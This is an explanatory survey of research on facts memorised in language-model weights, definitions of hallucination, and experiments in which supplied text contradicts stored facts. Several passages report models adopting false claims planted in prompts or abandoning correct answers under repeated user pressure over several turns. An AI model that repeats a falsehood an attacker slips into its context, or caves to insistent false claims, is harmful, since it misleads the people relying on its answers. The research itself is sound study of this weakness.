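# Memorised Facts in Large Language Models: Hallucination and Resistance to New Information

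## Memorised facts, supplied text and two kinds of hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training to fit an enormous body of writing. Because that writing contains facts, a trained model can often answer factual questions without looking anything up. People also give models text to work from, such as a search result, a contract or a correction typed into a chat. When that text disagrees with the facts stored in the weights, the model can give either answer. Researchers have measured how often models give each one, and the results range from almost always following the text to often not following it. Hallucination is the usual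 word for a model's confident errors, and depending on the definition, a stored answer that overrides a document either counts as a hallucination or prevents one.

### How facts get into the weights

A language model learns facts by learning to predict text. During training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, a formula scores how improbable it made the actual next token, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. Much of the early progress comes from learning grammar and stock phrases. But grammar alone doesn't predict the word after "The capital of Hungary is", so a model can do well on such sentences only if its weights encode the link between Hungary and Budapest. A memorised fact is one that the model can state from its weights alone, with no supporting text in the prompt. The literature mostly uses the term "parametric knowledge",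 because the weights are also called parameters.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed this process in small models trained on biographies of invented people. Learning had three phases. The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its score then plateaued at the best level achievable by knowing those statistics but nothing about any individual. Finally, it began to connect names with attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. When the model began to recall facts about particular people, it also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data.

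*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that language models can store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Which facts a model learns depends heavily on how often they appear in its training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, for instance Dante and Florence. As that count went from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55%. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that those questions were not simply harder. The team also trained a smaller model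 twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many such documents, which suggests that the documents had caused the higher accuracy.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one equation. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored about 8,900 of them for whether they were real and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the score followed

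quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for its share of the training data), and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fit explains 60% of the variance. With α at 1.48 and β at 0.46, a tenfold larger model gains as much as it would from a topic with more than a thousand times the literature. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, still scored only 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, against 0.90 on climate change.

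Their explanation is that each fact's signal competes with noise from other facts. A network stores more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap, and retrieving one brings in faint interference from the rest. Two facts in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N. The model recalls a fact when the fact's own signal is stronger than this interference. The signal grows as the fact is repeated, and the interference shrinks as the model gets more parameters. Smith and colleagues offer this as motivation for the curve rather than a derivation, and they had no access to any model's training data. Still, it gives a definite meaning to the idea that a model stores frequent facts more firmly, which is that their signals are further above the noise.

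A model can also learn a text without learning the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model on one fixed biography for each of 100,000 invented people. It predicted the opening tokens of the biographical details with more than 99% accuracy. They then taught it to answer questions about half of the people, but it answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. A model trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, answered 96.6% correctly. They examined the models' internal representations and found that varied biographies tied a person's employer to the person's name, while a single fixed biography tied it to the words before it, so a question containing only the name retrieved almost nothing. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports a similar benefit from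 paraphrase for models of 7 billion parameters and above, at least when they are trained in small batches.

Even when a model has properly memorised a fact, it may recall it when the question uses one name for the subject but not another. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked Pythia-12B, an open model, for David Guetta's occupation and got the right answer, DJ. When they asked about Jack Back, Guetta's pseudonym, the model answered "actor". In a preliminary test on the same model, 23.7% of such pairs of questions had one right answer and one wrong.

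### When the prompt contradicts the weights

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran tens of thousands of prompts of this form, taken from earlier work by Yu and colleagues. The text supplied with the question is the context, and here it is a counterfactual context because someone has deliberately made it false. London is the context answer, and Warsaw is the memorised answer, provided the model has memorised it. The clash between the two is a context–memory conflict. The model can also give a third answer or abstain, which means declining to answer or replying that it does not know.

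*Task Matters* (2025) places this beside two other kinds of conflict, following a survey by Xu and colleagues. In an inter-context conflict, the supplied passages contradict each other. Such conflicts are common on the open web. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, cite a finding that Google returns conflicting evidence for a quarter of unambiguous factual questions. In an intra-memory conflict, the contradiction is in the model's weights. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes it as a model giving different responses to similar inputs, mainly because its training data was inconsistent. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, expects it mainly for facts that change over time or that people dispute. The kinds can overlap. If the training data named three successive holders of an office, the model may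 have no single stored answer for a document to contradict.

Warsaw is the better answer to the Polish question if the user wants the truth. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, the prompt is right and the model's stored fact is out of date. Argentina held the men's football World Cup from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model with a knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends) before that match has Argentina stored as champion, and a user who puts the new result in the prompt wants the model to use it. In Liu and Roth's example, a document correctly names Matt Garman as chief executive of Amazon Web Services, but the model has memorised Andy Jassy. To the model, these prompts look much like the one about Poland, because in each case the text contradicts what is stored in the weights. Telling a true update from a false document therefore takes some further judgement about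 the source, the date or the plausibility of the claim. Without that judgement, a model will either resist every contradiction and give outdated answers, or repeat any falsehood that an attacker slips into its prompt.

Such conflicts may be less common in practice than the volume of research suggests. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and places them in the prompt before the model answers. Augenstein reports that documents returned by real retrieval systems rarely conflict with the model's memory, and that artificial datasets exaggerate how often models reject their context. Laboratory tests measure resistance only in cases of conflict, so their rates do not directly estimate how often a deployed search assistant goes wrong.

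### Two errors under one name

Two standards apply to a model's output. Factuality is agreement with the real world, and context-faithfulness is agreement with the supplied text, whether or not that text is true. The following examples show the combinations for a question about Poland's capital and a source that answers it.

| | Output true ("Warsaw") | Output false ("London") |
|---|---|---|
| Source true (gives Warsaw) | Factual and faithful | Neither factual nor faithful |
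| Source false (gives London) | Factual, unfaithful | Faithful, not factual |

The top row causes no trouble, since the two standards agree. In the bottom row, every answer that satisfies one of them violates the other. (An answer of "Kraków" would fail both.)

People use "hallucination" for both failures. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Later work widened it to fluent falsehoods, with or without a source. To show how much these meanings differ, Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address.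 A summarisation researcher might well call that a hallucination, while someone who studies open-domain question answering might call it correct.

They propose that anyone who reports hallucinations should first specify three things: the reference world that settles what is true, the part of that world the model has access to, and a conflict policy, which is a rule for which source to follow when sources disagree. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false given those three choices. This makes the evaluator decide whether "Warsaw" is the right response to the false document, which seems the most a definition can do here. Liu and colleagues also point out that a model can improve on tests of summary faithfulness while getting worse on factual accuracy.

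A little arithmetic shows when that happens. Suppose that in a share t of conflicts the text is right and the memory out of date, while in the rest the memory is right and the text false. Suppose also that the model gives the context answer at the same rate f in both situations and the memorised answer otherwise. Its faithfulness is then f, and its factual accuracy is

t·f + (1 − t)(1 − f).

Each extra point of faithfulness changes accuracy by 2t − 1 points, so accuracy rises if the text is right in more than half of the conflicts and falls if it is right in fewer. If a developer raises faithfulness, f, from 70% to 90%, accuracy climbs from 66% to 82% where the text is right in nine conflicts out of ten, as it might be in a well-kept archive of recent news. Where the text is right in only two out of ten, accuracy drops from 38% to 26%. The faithfulness score alone would show the same 20-point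 improvement in both cases. The solution is a model that follows true texts more often than false ones, which would have a separate value of f for each.

### Measuring resistance, and checking that there is something to resist

Three measures recur in this research. Closed-book accuracy is the share of factual questions that a model answers correctly with no context supplied. The context-following rate is the share of conflict cases in which it gives the context answer. The third comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, who took passages containing the answer to a question and swapped in a different answer, so that the United States, for example, declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. Their memorisation ratio is

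memorised answers ÷ (memorised answers + context answers).

The ratio excludes responses that are neither memorised answers nor context answers. A model that gives 30 of each scores 50%, and so does one that gives 2 of each and 56 other answers. The ratio is therefore best read alongside the raw counts.

A larger weakness of all the measures of conflict is that they are valid only if the model already knew the fact. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, each paired with a counterfactual passage, a model that knows the answers to 60 would give valid measurements only on those 60.

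| | Memorised answer | Context answer | Other | Context-following rate | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 known facts | 24 | 30 | 6 | 50% | 44% |
| 40 unknown facts | 0 | 36 | 4 | 90% | 0% |
| All 100 questions | 24 | 66 | 10 | 66% | 27% |

For the 40 unknown facts, the model has no memorised answer that conflicts with the passage, so it mostly copies the passage. A researcher who pools all 100 questions will report that the model follows its context two times in three, although it did so only half the time when the passage contradicted a memorised fact.

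Pooling distorts comparisons between models even more. Suppose a second model has memorised 90 of the answers to the same 100 questions, but behaves exactly like the first both on facts it has memorised and on facts it hasn't. Over all 100 questions, its context-following rate is 54% and its memorisation ratio is 40%. It looks distinctly more resistant to supplied text than the first model, but only because it has memorised more answers. Any claim that factually accurate models make poor use of supplied text must first account for this effect.

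Longpre and colleagues filtered their questions by a different test, keeping those that the model answered correctly when the prompt included the true passage. A model can pass by copying "Germany" from the passage, so the filter shows that it can read the passage, but not whether it had memorised the answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that, as a result, the model may never have known the original answer to some questions with a very low memorisation ratio, and that the ratio does not separate these from questions where the model knew the answer but followed the text.

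When the prompt named a false author for a book, the smaller models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested almost never gave the author they were supposed to have memorised. But the GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, recalled none of the authors even without the false statement, so they had no memorised answer for the prompt to override. On capital cities, models of 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% without a false statement, so for those the prompt did conflict with memorised facts.

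There is less agreement on how strict the closed-book check should be. A model might answer one question correctly by luck, or wrongly because of awkward phrasing or an unfamiliar name. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as known only if the model answers four questions about it correctly, each in most of eight attempts. Two of the questions run in the reverse direction, for example from the venue to the band that first played there instead of from the band to the venue. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of the facts in the study when the prompt contained the Wikipedia text that originally led up to them, but they failed the stricter test on 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer without first reasoning in writing. A conflict study that used this test would discard a quarter or more of its questions even for models like these.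 Most of the discarded questions would be about obscure facts, where recall failed most often, so the remaining questions would lean towards famous ones.

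## Experiments that contradict a known fact in the prompt

Two early studies put false answers into prompts and got nearly opposite results. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, while Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had a language model write new passages supporting the false answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) quantifies the difference: models kept the memorised answer about 47% of the time with swapped names, but gave the context answer about 96% of the time with fluent text. Much of that gap comes from how coherent the passages are, though results vary widely around both figures.

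### Swapped names and fluent passages

Software by Longpre and colleagues replaces every mention of the answer, usually with a name of the same type, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. In one altered passage, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven and keeps the keys to the kingdom. Human graders found the new name grammatical in 84% of altered passages, compared with 98% for the originals. However, a grammatical passage can still contain details that contradict the new name, and most of the details in the Mary Quant passage still point to Saint Peter.

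Xie and colleagues gave both kinds of passage to the same models. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 often kept the memorised answer when the passage had a swapped name, but mostly gave the context answer when the passage was fluent. One swapped passage calls London the capital of the USA but mentions the Washington Monument in the same sentence, and ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. The researchers had ChatGPT write the fluent passages from scratch. One of them calls Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the French government's website as proof and places the royal palace there, so nothing in it points to Paris.

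Xie and colleagues also checked more carefully that a model had a memory to contradict. They dropped questions that the model declined to answer without a passage, and questions on which it changed its answer after reading its own supporting explanation. They kept questions that the model had answered wrongly, because a wrong answer can be memorised as firmly as a right one.

The 96% matches ChatGPT's score on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, when the prompt held two fluent passages that both supported the false answer. Its memorisation ratio was 3.7%. Across the eight models, the ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%, with GPT-4 at 8.9%. Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases in which a model kept its memorised answer despite a fluent passage. They attributed 34 of these to flaws in the test, because the passage was ambiguous, the false answer went against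 common sense, or the question hinted at the memorised answer.

The 47% is harder to interpret because resistance in the older study depended heavily on the questions and answers the models had been trained on. Longpre and colleagues further trained T5, a family of Google models, on Natural Questions, a collection of questions with answers in Wikipedia. The memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from that training set and 27.1% on new questions with familiar answers, but only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. On the familiar material, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

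The further training may also have taught the models to discount passages. It paired each question with a document from a search system, and the document did not always contain the answer. Models trained with a less reliable search system had higher memorisation ratios, and models trained only on passages containing the answer rarely answered from memory. The two studies therefore differ in their models as well as their passages, so the side-by-side test by Xie and colleagues is better evidence for the effect of coherence than the gap between 47% and 96%.

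Fouilhé and colleagues later found a similar result in other models. They replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim. The share of context answers rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points, and 27 models then gave the context answer at least 90% of the time. Qwen3-Base-8B, an open model from Alibaba, had the largest increase, from 39% to 97%.

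A fluent passage is usually longer than a bare claim, however, and it often makes the claim more than once. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, separated repetition from detail by giving models short pieces of false evidence and letting them choose between the memorised answer, the context answer and "uncertain". These are GPT-4's results on Natural Questions:

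| False evidence in the prompt | Memorised answer | Context answer |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| The same sentence three times | 17.3% | 80.9% |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 11.3% | 87.3% |
| Three sentences with invented supporting detail | 39.9% | 58.6% |

(The last row covers slightly fewer questions, on which 48.8% of answers were still the memorised ones after one plain sentence.) Adding invented detail reduced memorised answers much less than restating the false answer did. Some of the apparent effect of coherence may therefore come from repeating the false answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found something similar in Pythia, a family of open research models. When they stated a false capital twice instead of once, models of every size favoured it in 85–97% of cases.

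All of these prompts contained evidence for the false answer only. A search engine is likely to return pages on both sides, and Xie and colleagues found that models kept the memorised answer much more often when the prompt contained evidence for both answers. With one fluent passage for each answer, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio rose from 3.7% to 43.0%, and GPT-4's from 8.9% to 65.4%. With two passages for the false answer and one for the memorised answer, GPT-4 kept the memorised answer about half the time.

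When the researchers cut the passage supporting the false answer down to the answer alone, ChatGPT's context-following rate fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. The same cut to the passage supporting the memorised answer had almost no effect. The order of the passages also affected some models. Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, had a memorisation ratio of 33% when the passage supporting its memorised answer came first and 83% when it came last.

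### Capital cities and larger models

The test with false capitals comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They paired each country with the capitals of all the others, which gave 62,992 prompts. They mainly studied Pythia, because its training text is public and they could count how often each name occurs in it. Pythia-1.4B gave the memorised answer 43% of the time and the context answer 26% of the time.

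Models gave the memorised answer more often when the country's name was more frequent in the training text. They also did so more often when the false capital was a well-known city, so they accepted Beijing as the false capital less often than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models gave more memorised answers overall. This increase began at smaller model sizes for the most frequently mentioned countries than for rarer ones.

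The finding about the false name conflicts with that of Longpre and colleagues, who saw more answers taken from the context when the substitute was a more popular person, at least on familiar questions. One possible explanation is that Beijing has a strong link to China that competes with the prompt, whereas a celebrity's name has no such link. Neither study tested this.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2026 on 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen3 families and Mistral's open Ministral-3 family. They used 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries and about 1,900 more on five other relations. The table shows the average share of memorised answers and its rank correlation with model size, which would be +1 if the share always rose with size and 0 if size made no difference. The last three columns compare post-trained models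 with base models of the same size, in percentage points.

| Relation | Prompts | Memorised answers | Correlation with size | Qwen3 post-training | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Author of a book | 500 | 18% | +0.81 | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
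| Company headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| Pooled | | 24% | +0.53 | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

Larger models give more memorised answers (the pooled correlation is 0.53), partly because they have memorised more facts. Over the six relations, closed-book accuracy rose from 13% to 53% between the smallest and largest Pythia models, and from 28% to 64% in Qwen3-Base. The correlation is near 0.8 for athletes, books and companies, but below 0.5 for capitals and official languages, which the larger models had mostly memorised. Small models often had not memorised a book's author or a company's founder, so they followed the prompt because they had no memorised answer to give instead.

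For capitals, the comparison can be limited to models that knew the facts. In Qwen3-Base, the share of memorised answers, averaged over the published frequency bands, rose from about 13% at 1.7 billion parameters to about 28% at 14 billion. All of these models are large enough to have known most of the capitals, so growing knowledge alone doesn't explain the increase. But in Pythia, the share fell from about 64% at 2.8 billion parameters to 34% at 6.9 billion, then rose to 44% at 12 billion. Size seems to have a real effect in some model families, but the effect isn't steady or universal.

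Small models can also appear to follow the context because they copy whatever city they have just read. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the false statement to a true denial, "The capital of Poland is not London", and compared the probabilities of the correct city and the city named in the prompt. Pythia-160M gave the higher probability to the city in the prompt in 96% of cases after the false claim and in 97% after the denial. For Pythia-12B, the share fell from 51% to 9%. A context-following rate would rank Pythia-160M near the top, although it was hardly following the context in any useful sense.

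#### Frequency

Seventeen of the 31 models met Fouilhé and colleagues' criterion for an effect of a country's frequency. Pythia-12B gave the memorised capital 11% of the time for the rarest tenth of countries and 75% for the most frequent tenth. The effect disappeared in two of the largest models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

Qwen3-14B is weak evidence because it gave almost no memorised answers for any group of countries, so its rate could hardly fall further for rare ones. Two other models are more informative. Qwen3-32B gave the memorised answer in about 12% of cases and the 14-billion-parameter base model in roughly 28%, and neither showed a trend. One explanation is that Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, so it may have seen even rare countries often enough to memorise them well. Another is that the frequency estimates were wrong for Qwen3. Its training data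 is private, so the researchers had to use word counts from a general collection of web pages, Wikipedia and news.

#### Post-training

Post-training did not consistently raise or lower the rate of memorised answers. On average, it lowered the rate by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. The direction also varied within Qwen3. On book authors, post-training lowered the rate by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and raised it by 7.2 points in the 14-billion-parameter model.

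The test was unusual for post-trained models. To keep the input identical for all 31 models, Fouilhé and colleagues sent raw text without the chat formatting that marks a user's turn, and they read only the first ten tokens of each reply. This left no room for reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering, as they normally do. The results show that post-training can shift the balance far in either direction, but they are a poor guide to how these models behave in a chat.

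#### Wording

The wording of the question had the largest effect. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and tried five endings, including the original question-and-answer form, the plain opening "The capital of Poland is" and the same words after "Of course". Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital in 0% of cases with the question-and-answer form and in 95% with "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The effect was small in GPT-2, between 7 and 16 percentage points, and grew with model size in Pythia, from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest.

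Qwen3-14B had therefore memorised the facts, but a researcher who used only the original form would have concluded that its answers just follow the prompt. The frequency test has the same problem because it used only that form. The differences between forms also weaken the closed-book check a little, because Fouilhé and colleagues used the plain opening to check which facts had been memorised and then tested the models with the question-and-answer form.

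### How firmly the model holds the fact

Frequency in the training data is an indirect measure of how well a model has memorised something. Li and colleagues measured memory strength from the model's own answers. They asked each question in seven paraphrases without any evidence, grouped the answers that agreed, and computed

S = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the seven answers in group i. The score is 0 if all seven agree and −1.95 if all seven differ. One dissenting answer already lowers it to −0.41, which puts the question outside their top band of −0.25 to 0. That band therefore contains only questions on which the model gave the same answer every time.

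In each of the six models tested, memorised answers became more common as memory strength increased. This helps to explain why results vary so much between datasets. GPT-4 kept the memorised answer after one contradicting sentence in 50.0% of cases on Natural Questions but only 13.3% on PopQA, which has many more obscure subjects. The results in which Xie and colleagues found models most receptive to contradicting information also came from PopQA.

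Memory strength was much less useful for predicting which models would resist. Llama 3.2-3B had the weakest memory of the six, yet on Natural Questions it kept the memorised answer in 26% of cases, second only to GPT-4. Claude 3.5, with a strong memory, did so in 2.0%, but it gave the context answer in only 56.4% of cases because it answered "uncertain" in the other 41.6%. Llama 2-70B gave the context answer in 96.9%. The two models still have almost the same memorisation ratio, about 3%, because the ratio excludes "uncertain" answers.

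A model may reject a document because it firmly remembers a different answer, or because the document says something implausible. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both influences with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. They changed the answer in the accompanying document, replacing numbers with values from a tenth of the true number to ten times as much, and names with alternatives from slightly different to absurd.

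Across the dataset, models gave the document's answer less often the further it was from the original answer. For example, the reference gives 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

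Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer the model gave without a document. For each 10-point increase in that probability, the context-following rate fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Confidence and plausibility both affect the result, so a false document is most effective when it contradicts an answer in which the model has low confidence and offers a plausible value instead.

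Their design also separates documents that mislead from documents that correct:

| | Gave a false document's answer when the model's own was right | Gave a true document's answer when the model's own was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |

Both 2024 models followed true text more often than false text. Claude Opus was much better at distinguishing the two, and was no less likely to accept a correction. A single context-following rate would have made it look more resistant to new information in general. The test made true and false text easier to tell apart than they often are in practice, because some of the false values were absurd and a model is probably less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model would presumably distinguish them less well when a document contains a plausible error about a fact the model remembers only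 vaguely.

### Long prompts

In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle a contradiction surrounded by a lot of other text, as in a long contract or a pile of search results. For each model, they collected 300 questions that it answered consistently from memory. They then placed a passage that agreed or disagreed with the memorised answer among increasing amounts of irrelevant text, up to about 30,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 120,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the passage disagreed, the models gave the memorised answer more often as the prompt grew. The models also gave the passage's answer less often when it conflicted with memory than when it agreed, by up to 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

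The models may have failed to find the passage in long prompts, rather than memory gaining strength as prompts get longer. A model that overlooks the passage answers from memory, which gives the right answer when the passage agrees with memory and looks like resistance when it doesn't. The experiment can't separate oversight from resistance, although the result is the same for someone who relies on the output.

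Extra documents can help a model resist a false one. Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the one with the answer. When GPT-4o's own answer was right, it gave a false document's answer 38% of the time, down from 58%. Its rate of giving a true document's answer fell only from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus's rate of giving a true document's answer fell further, from 90% to 78%, mostly because more of its answers matched neither the document nor its memory.

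In short prompts, the kind of text matters more than its length. Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the false capital and the question. The share of context answers rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but fell by 38.8 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model. When the prose came first and the false statement came directly before the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the context answer in only 41% of cases. In the larger Pythia models, unlike the plant prose, adding more true statements about other countries' capitals between the false statement and the question mostly lowered the share of context answers. No simple rule about recency or length explains these results, and coherent supporting text was the only addition that raised the share of context answers in every model.

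### From one false sentence to ordinary use

A one-sentence contradiction is a good way to compare conditions. A researcher can change only the fame of a country or the number of repetitions, and attribute any difference in the results to that change. The absolute rates are much less useful, since different wording can change one model's rate from 0% to 95%.

The results also depend on how the model interprets the task. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt that calls London the capital of Poland and then asks for the capital is ambiguous, because it could be asking for the real capital or the one just named. In ordinary use, a date, a source or the rest of the conversation often makes clear which is meant. The prompt also gives no reason to believe the false claim, whereas a real document that reports a change usually explains what happened.

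Recent commercial models almost always follow a single contradicting sentence in a user's message. Jeripity Venkata put one false but assertive sentence before each of 450 questions from PopQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered with the false claim in 99.1% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 97.6%. Many of the subjects were obscure, so in some cases the models probably didn't know the correct answer. But even for the most popular third of subjects, four of the five models he tested answered with the false claim at least 94% of the time, and the fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, did so 72% of the time. The rates fell when the model had already stated its own answer.

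All the sentences were false, so these rates cannot show whether the models would treat a genuine correction differently. The capital-city tests have the same limitation. They are also limited to facts that almost never change, whereas people often give a model new information because something has changed.

A model's answer can also change later in the conversation. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested small models on facts they could state under two different wordings, pressing them to accept a false answer over up to four turns. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2-3B gave in on 92.5% and 95.8% of the facts, respectively. When asked again in the same conversation, the DeepSeek model returned to the correct answer in all 62 cases, while Llama did so in 24 of 300.

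They then examined 46 of Llama's failures from a separate run, using the same final question each time and telling the model to disregard earlier claims. With the full conversation still in the prompt, it answered 16 correctly. When they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, it answered 42 correctly. Llama had retained the facts, but the argument in the prompt kept it from stating them. A test that stopped at the first false answer would have rated the two models almost equally.

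## Experiments that change the task or make the model answer first

In the tests with false capitals, the contradiction comes before the question, and the model gets no instruction about which source to trust. In ordinary use, people often object after reading the model's answer, or tell it to use only a certain document. Researchers who add either step get very different results from the same models.

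Jeripity Venkata argues that this explains most of the disagreement in the field. He sorts conflict experiments into three regimes. When the prompt contains only a contradicting text, he expects the answer to depend on the quality of that text. When the model's own answer also competes with the text, he expects the outcome to depend on how well the model knows the fact. When the instructions name a source, he expects the model to follow them.

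### Making the model answer first

His study used 9,970 calls to five models, most of them on 450 questions from PopQA. He divided the questions into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, which ranged from 27 to 492,490 views a month. Each model first answered every question with nothing else in the prompt.

He then introduced a false answer in three ways. The simplest prompt put one false sentence before the question, such as "John Farrow directed *Breaking Bad*." The second also told the model what it had answered earlier. In the third, a two-turn conversation, the model's own answer appeared as its previous reply. The user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

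| Model | Closed-book accuracy | False sentence alone | Told what it had said | After its own reply | After its own reply, least-viewed third | After its own reply, most-viewed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
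| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 became clearly more resistant only when their own answer appeared as an earlier reply, not when the user told them "you said X". Jeripity Venkata suggests that commercial models treat that statement as one more claim by the user. Llama resisted about equally in both conditions, and Gemini hardly resisted in either.

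The models were less likely to give the false answer when the subject was well known. Llama gave it for 84.6% of questions about the least-viewed subjects and 53.8% of those about the most-viewed. Across the five models, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of a false answer by 31–40%. The number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, did not help predict false answers once he accounted for page views. He had used edits as a sign that a fact might have competing versions, but the count includes edits to the whole entry, not just to the fact in question.

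Part of this effect may come from pooling facts the models had memorised with facts they had not. Closed-book accuracy was only 40–62%, so many of the models' initial answers were wrong. Models have probably memorised more of the facts about famous subjects, and that alone would produce more resistance in the most-viewed group. Jeripity Venkata separated right from wrong initial answers only in the test that told models what those answers were. In that test, Llama gave the false answer to 83.0% of the questions it had first got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. Claude and GPT-5.5 showed almost no difference, but they barely resisted the false answers in that test.

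The study has other weaknesses, some of which its single author acknowledges:

- The two-turn prompt differs from the others in two ways, because it includes the model's earlier reply and also warns that a source disagrees. Either could have raised resistance.
- He scored replies by searching for matching strings of text. This can miss short surnames, and it could count a reply that mentions the false answer only to reject it.
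- A quarter of DeepSeek's replies in the two-turn test matched neither answer, so the model kept its own answer only about 21% of the time.
- He drew the false answers at random from names of the right type, and some were absurd. John Farrow died in 1963, 45 years before *Breaking Bad* began. Another prompt made an Assyrian king the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A model that knows a subject well can more easily spot such errors, which would also make famous facts look more resistant. When he removed the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the bare sentence, its effect of fame shrank but remained.

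The paper's discussion of safety also gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%. The correct figure is 71.0%, and 94.6% is the rate for obscure facts.

### Why an earlier answer matters

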